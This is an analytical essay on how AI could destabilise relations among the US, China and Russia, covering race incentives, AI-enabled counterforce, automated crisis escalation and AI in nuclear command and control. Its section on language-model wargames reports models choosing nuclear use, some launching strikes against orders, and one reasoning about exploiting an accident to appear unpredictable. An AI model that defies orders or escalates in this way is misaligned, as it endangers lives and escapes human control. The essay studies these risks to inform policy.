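A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in military power. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or interfere in time, and there would be much less to win. But developers are also most likely to lose control of their AI during a sudden jump. The advantage must also be great enough to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, and that prospect gives the rival an overwhelming reason to attack before the project is complete. It might try a cyberattack or a limited missile strike, hoping that the leader would not start a nuclear war in response.

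According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the technology's importance, did not know about the project, or expected to win themselves. They reject the first possibility because people who want to race assume that governments understand how important the technology is. A project large enough to build superintelligence would probably be too big to hide. And if the rivals have a real chance of winning, the race is so close that the leader may lose it.

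The argument that a decisive lead would provoke an attack is weakest where it assumes that everyone understands the stakes equally well. If American officials believed AI could give them a decisive advantage and Chinese leaders did not, the United States could race without provoking an attack. But it could not rely on China's indifference for long. The Communist Party's theory journal has already published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", and an American crash programme would itself strongly suggest that there was something to fear.

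An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is more pessimistic about the same contest. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology could destroy them but race anyway because they fear losing the race more. As in the trust game, racing is rational only for a government that is fairly sure its rival will go ahead. The article is right, however, that mutual danger doesn't by itself make anyone stop.

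### Could AI disarm a nuclear rival?

The argument depends on whether AI could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. To do that, it would have to find and destroy a rival's weapons before launch or intercept them after launch. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence might be able to do either.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also raises concerns, and notes that military planners have long considered a counterforce attack, in which one nuclear power uses its weapons to cripple the other's.

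Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. Before the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol, detection technology would be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's designers had expected at the end of its life.

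This example is not a forecast. It also leaves out that AI could help engineers build quieter submarines and better decoys. A navy that discovered a new way to detect submarines would still have to build the sensors, spread them across an ocean and test them, probably while the other side watched.

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state with well-prepared nuclear forces would remain safe even from a far more intelligent attacker. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform correctly the first time, because no one can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably calculate the chance of success.

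The chance falls quickly as the number of targets grows. Suppose a state has 100 mobile missiles, each with one warhead, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent

Now add a shield that stops nine out of ten of the missiles that survive. Each missile's chance of getting through falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance that none gets through rises to

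0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90 per cent

This is the arithmetic behind China's objection to Golden Dome. But even with a success rate that no armed force has come near, the attacker would face a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The calculation also assumes that the outcome for each missile is independent of the others. The attacker would do much better if one breakthrough revealed every launcher, but it might miss them all if the enemy had fooled its software.

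Defenders have many ways to lower an attacker's odds of success. They can build cheap decoys and move launchers at random, so that no intelligence can predict where the launchers will go. In a RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) advises the American armed forces to use AI for deception, which would help the side that is hiding. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies could not follow them.

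A cyberattack on nuclear command needs no new sensors, but governments can make it harder by disconnecting more of their systems from outside networks. Even if an attacker got in, the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the defender regained control.

Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or release decoys, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle a bomb into an enemy city. Fearon answers the possible objection that AI would catch the smugglers too by saying that we can't argue usefully about policy if we assume AI can do anything we can imagine. Rendall and colleagues report the opposite worry, that people may be no better at guessing how a superintelligence would defeat them than gorillas would be at guessing how humans would defeat gorillas.

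Fearon's argument is the stronger one for any AI that governments can plan for. Great intelligence does not remove the need to build things, and a defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive an attack. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the United States has not been able to force it to give them up. If Fearon is right, a large lead in AI might bring wealth and better conventional weapons without being decisive, and a rival would have much less reason to attack.

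Mueller stresses, however, that the rival has to believe this. Countermeasures also take time, and some create dangers of their own. A missile that accepts no signals after launch is safe from hackers, but its owner can't call it back. Fearon thinks a carefully planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more that, in a serious crisis, each side might fear the other was about to strike.

### Would faster progress be safer?

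In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far ahead anyone is. The early Cold War was also uncertain, and it saw crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open transition would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments predict how a rival will react to an action such as a blockade, and so avoid starting a war by mistake. Rivals could run simulations under shared rules without handing over their models.

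Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and companies could follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of their computing facilities. If the leader sped up in secret, the period of uncertainty would be shorter, but the uncertainty would be much greater. Moving faster also leaves less time to establish that openness. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warns in the same volume that competition already leads companies to spend less time testing their models before release.

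A better forecast would not always prevent a war either. A government whose AI correctly predicted that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would have more reason to attack. Better information prevents wars caused by misunderstanding, but in Fearon's theory of rising powers, war can break out even when both sides understand the situation perfectly.

A series of RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), offers a little evidence of how people would respond. Participants recommended what the American government should do about the development of AGI, and their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The exercises can't show what a president would do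 with real lives at stake, but they suggest that belief in a decisive lead encourages haste as well as aggression.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a strategy that doesn't depend on guessing who will win or when. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, while keeping as many options open as possible. These preparations would reduce what a rival could gain by attacking American data centres, but the rival might still see them as a sign that the United States was getting ready to race in safety. They would therefore work better alongside some of the openness that Kreps wants.

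### Who would be responsible

The danger of an attack comes more from a state's position in the AI race than from its character, because a decisive lead tempts the state that is behind to attack the leader. The United States leads at present, so American policy is more likely to provoke an attack and China is more likely to attempt sabotage. If China took the lead, American officials would face the same temptation. They might not resist it, since the United States has bombed Iran's nuclear sites and once considered bombing China's.

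Most of the debate is about China, but by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, Russia might be more tempted to attack an American project. A state that hopes to win has less reason to disrupt the race, and China is only months behind. Russia has almost no hope of building the best AI, but it has a large nuclear arsenal and experienced saboteurs. However, it is much less able than China to benefit from a delay, since someone else would still finish first.

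A large lead also has contradictory effects. It gives the leader time to test its systems, which is an advantage in models of racing developers. But it also leaves the follower with less hope of catching up, and so more reason to attack. The leader can avoid this danger only by using some of its time to reassure the follower, such as by opening its largest data centres to inspection. Demands for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance alarm the follower instead.

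A state that struck first because it feared what a rival's AI research might lead to would bear the main responsibility for the war, even if the rival had been reckless. Bombing a data centre is an act of war, unlike building one, and Mueller notes that a preventive attack is usually illegal, though a pre-emptive one may be legal. The leading state would bear more of the responsibility if it had openly threatened to use its advantage to disarm others, because the attacker's fear would then be reasonable.

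Neither Washington nor Beijing yet behaves as if it were about to face this choice, but Taiwan could become dangerous sooner. China could cut off most of the supply of new American AI chips by blockading the island, without attacking American soil. But Pruet and colleagues estimate that more than five million AI processors are already in the United States, so a blockade would do little to stop a project that was nearly finished. It would also start the war over Taiwan that both governments have been trying to avoid.

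## Whether automation makes a crisis harder to control

Automation could lead to a war that nobody decided to start, whereas bombing a rival's data centre is a deliberate act. People who worry about this usually blame the technology, since software that misreads a radar track is dangerous whether it belongs to the United States, China or Russia. If they are right, anyone looking for a single destabilising state will miss much of the danger.

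### How machines could push a crisis towards war

The most familiar worry is that automation will speed up a crisis. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take half as long. After officers have checked the warning, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. AI could lengthen that time by sorting sensor data faster. But it could also shorten it by helping an attacker find mobile launchers, because a country whose launchers can stay hidden for only an hour has to decide sooner whether to fire them.

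Operators may also trust a machine too much. In March 2003 the software of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and shot the jet down, killing both airmen. A little training may not prevent such mistakes. In an experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found in 2024 that people who knew just a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much. Those who knew nothing tended to distrust it, and those who knew a lot were better at judging when to follow it.

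Two automated systems can trigger each other, as trading programs did on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and mostly recovered within the hour. A five-second halt in one futures market stopped the fall. No one has the authority to impose a similar pause on two rival navies.

An enemy can also plant false data. In June 2021 someone faked the tracking signals of a British and a Dutch warship so that both seemed to be approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed them in port in Odesa. A person could check the signals against the webcams, but software that relied on the signals alone would have reported two NATO warships approaching the base. A third country could use the same trick to start a conflict between two others.

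When an automated system acts, the other side may not know whether anyone ordered it to. If a drone sinks a ship, the country operating the drone may need hours to find out why. If it then blames a malfunction, the victim has only its word for that, and a country that had ordered the attack would also claim a malfunction.

### An invented encounter at sea

The following incident is invented. An American and a Chinese patrol boat, both uncrewed and armed, meet at night in the South China Sea.

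| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The boats are 3 kilometres apart. Each has instructions to keep its distance and to defend itself. |
| 02:03 | The Chinese boat swerves to avoid a fishing boat and ends up heading for the American one. |
| 02:04 | The American boat's software classifies the turn as an attack run and switches on its targeting radar. |
| 02:05 | The Chinese boat's software detects the radar, treats it as preparation to fire and starts jamming. The jamming also cuts the American boat's link to its operator. |
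| 02:06 | Under the American boat's instructions, jamming combined with an approach counts as hostile. It fires a warning burst. |
| 02:07 | The Chinese boat fires back, and the American boat sinks it. |
| 02:10 | The Chinese duty officer has a recording of a radar lock and gunfire. The American duty officer has a lost connection. |
| 02:20 | A Chinese destroyer with nearly 300 people on board heads for the spot. American officers still can't say what their boat did. |

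Neither boat malfunctioned. Each instruction was reasonable by itself, but both sides kept their instructions secret, so neither side's engineers could test theirs against the other's. After the Chinese boat turned, the American operator had two minutes to intervene before losing the link.

Instructing the American boat to withdraw as soon as it lost contact with its operator would have prevented the sinking. But an enemy could then drive it away with a cheap jammer. The same vulnerability to jamming led both armies in Ukraine to build drones that need no link to an operator.

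A crisis is also easier to stop when the craft involved have no people on board. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft. Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed about 150 people, because he thought it was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. In the invented incident, both governments can still treat the sinking as a matter of money until the destroyer arrives.

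### Language models as national leaders

Researchers cannot stage a real crisis, so several teams have had language models play the leaders in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had the same model run all eight invented nations in each simulation, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set models against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models standalone multiple-choice questions about real states.

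| Study | Models | Runs | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2, and a GPT-4 without safety training | 10 per model in each of 3 scenarios (neutral, invasion, cyberattack) | 0 to 0.2 per cent of actions; about 7 per cent for the GPT-4 without safety training |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games across 7 scenarios | Tactical weapons in 95 per cent of games |
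| Jensen and colleagues | 8, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76 escalation scenarios in many versions, each asked 5 times | Under 2 per cent of answers for every model; nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent |

The percentages are not directly comparable. A 14-day run in the 2024 study contained hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5's 0.2 per cent in the neutral scenario means more than one nuclear action per run. Even so, the findings of the two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether newer models are reckless or restrained.

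GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's. The setting must explain most of this gap. In Payne's games one side had to win, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. Deadlines made a particularly large difference, as GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

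Other experiments also suggest that instructions strongly affect whether models escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons against each other only when that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. This was based on only a few runs. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 study with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent.

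A short instruction is an easy safeguard to add, but it depends on the person writing the prompt. A general who is losing a war might describe the situation much as Payne's scenarios did, with a deadline and defeat treated as unacceptable.

Newer models are not clearly safer than those of 2024. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against orders and better reasoning did not prevent it. In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight concessions available. Nuclear moves led the rival to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

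Payne also tested the effect of accidents. The game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and notified only that player. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began when the game escalated a drastic but more limited move by GPT-5.2. At least one model's reasoning covered ways to exploit its own accident, since the accident might make it look unpredictable to its rival.

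### Models beside people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison between language models and experts. In its wargame, 214 national security specialists, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese militia sailors. Three OpenAI models played the same game, 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

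GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon find targets, but all three models were more likely to hold fire unless the other side fired first. The models were also bad at imitating particular people. Their choices did not differ significantly whether Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting what Putin or Xi might do.

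Later models also differ more from human players as a crisis develops. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with teams of American business students in four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, after events had moved beyond the briefing, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Both students and models chose harsher measures as the crisis went on.

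### Whether models treat the three countries alike

AI models can give different advice in a crisis depending on which country they are advising. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on scenarios that were identical except for the countries involved. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 9.6 per cent of answers when advising the United States, 12.3 per cent for China and 16.9 per cent for Russia. The gaps were wider for DeepSeek's Chinese model, at 12.5, 18.8 and 25.7 per cent. Some of the difference may reflect real doctrine, because answers on China's behalf sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

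The pattern isn't stable across studies. Elbaum and Panter cite an earlier benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), Fitoussi changed only the country names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, and never struck the United States when it played China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same game in different languages, and some were far less likely to recommend a strike in Japanese than in English.

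These differences could mislead a military staff that used a model to predict a rival's actions. An American officer who asked what Russia would do next might get an answer that overstated the threat, and prepare accordingly.

### What the games can show

None of these games is a good forecast of how a real staff would behave. Officers argue with one another, ask for more information and sometimes telephone the other side. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play their scenarios, so no one knows how often experts would have chosen nuclear weapons in them. Matlin (2026) adds in *Position* that in open-ended games a model may control both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. In the 2024 study, for instance, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of every move.

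The games are better evidence of how reliable a model's advice is. Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation prompt five times and got the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

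Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and order a nuclear launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering these systems before the necessary safeguards are in place. The danger depends on which tasks the AI is given.

Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that warning is already partly automatic. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand, and the same alarm would seem 91 per cent likely to be real. If AI cut false alarms to one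 day in 100,000, an alarm in that crisis would seem 99 per cent likely to be real. Leaders who had overestimated the danger would then be even more likely to act on any false alarm that did occur.

Checking one sensor against a second, separate one greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm. If satellites and ground radars each gave false alarms independently on one day in 10,000, both would do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. This protection disappears if one AI program processes both sets of data and makes the same error with each. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats such single points of failure as one of three main influences on nuclear risk from AI, along with the role of people and whether AI favours attack or defence. Developers also have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so they would have to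 use simulated ones.

Planning is slower, so people have time to check it. AI could help planners keep limited options up to date, so that a leader would not have to choose between a massive strike and doing nothing. But it could also help them find a first strike that seemed likely to work.

AI advice is riskier during a crisis because nobody has time to check it. A model that summarises a thousand reports for a president has to leave out nearly everything, and that may include the one report that casts doubt on a suspected attack. A program that only searched the reports and showed the originals would be safer.

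Automatic launch is the worst use of automation, because a false warning would start a war before anyone had a chance to question it. Even Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, kept a human crew. But automatic launch has some appeal to a government that wants its threats believed. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control.

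### What a human in the loop can do

A person is "in the loop" if a weapon waits for their approval, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it. The Patriot crew of 2003 were in the loop and could have refused to fire, but they had a minute to decide, and most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the machine they were supposed to be checking. Similarly, a president who orders a launch because of false information controls the decision but not the information it is based on.

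Rivera and colleagues worry that leaders who rely on AI advice may come to approve it with little thought, so that the model's recommendations in effect become the decisions. This would break no rule, and a person would still sign every order.

Human control is most useful when the operator has grounds to doubt the machine, as Stanislav Petrov did. In September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. He knew that the system was unfinished, thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and had no confirmation from ground radars. He correctly reported a false alarm. An officer whose system had worked perfectly for ten years might have believed the warning.

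Armed forces could try to keep officers willing to doubt automated warnings. Airport security software inserts fake pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and a warning centre could insert false alarms into its drills so that officers got used to overruling the machine. Officers would also need to know that nobody would punish them for doing so. Stanislav Petrov's superiors reprimanded him after he correctly judged a Soviet missile warning to be false in 1983, officially for leaving gaps in his logbook.

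### The case for better warning

Automation can also prevent mistakes. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had already opened his nuclear briefcase when it became clear that the rocket would not land in Russia. Simple software that compared the radar track with a list of notified launches could have ended the scare within seconds.

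Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. That seems right for early warning, provided the AI adds a source of information and doesn't replace one. Rivals even share an interest in better warning, because Americans are safer if Russian radar crews can recognise a research rocket. Sunlight on clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and modern image software would probably have identified the reflection.

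The argument that faster warning gives commanders more time is weaker for weapons at sea or in the air. The extra time helps only if a commander uses it to think. If a navy connects a faster sensor to a gun that fires automatically, the extra speed does not help the navy recognise a mistake.

### How much depends on the state

American forces probably have the most AI that could fail, and their commanders have orders to adopt more of it quickly. The United States also keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, before any enemy warhead lands. But its crews have a lot of combat experience with machines that make mistakes. The Patriot shooting led to a public British inquiry, which helped other armed forces learn from it.

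China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first should give its leaders more time, because they can wait for an attack to land before they respond. That advantage is shrinking, since the US Department of Defense thinks China is preparing to launch on warning too. Chinese leaders dislike delegating decisions, which might make them wary of autonomous weapons. But the PLA criticises some of its own officers for being unable to judge a situation or make decisions, a complaint known as the "five incapables". Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer software, and because China has not fought recently, they have had few chances to learn how software fails in combat.

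Russia combines a low stated threshold for nuclear use with a high tolerance for accidents. Its nuclear doctrine of November 2024 allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones is crossing its border. A person or a program has to judge whether the information is reliable and whether the launch is large enough to count. Ukraine sends large numbers of drones into Russia on many nights, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, so its leaders are evidently more careful than the doctrine requires. They are much less careful with conventional drones, which they test over cities.

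The technology therefore creates the same temptations everywhere, but states can choose how far to give in to them. An accident is most likely with Russia, whose drones already fly close to NATO's borders. An accident between the United States and China, which both want large numbers of uncrewed vessels around Taiwan, would probably be more dangerous. If the American duty officer in the invented incident telephoned the PLA at 02:10 to explain, there is a good chance nobody would answer.
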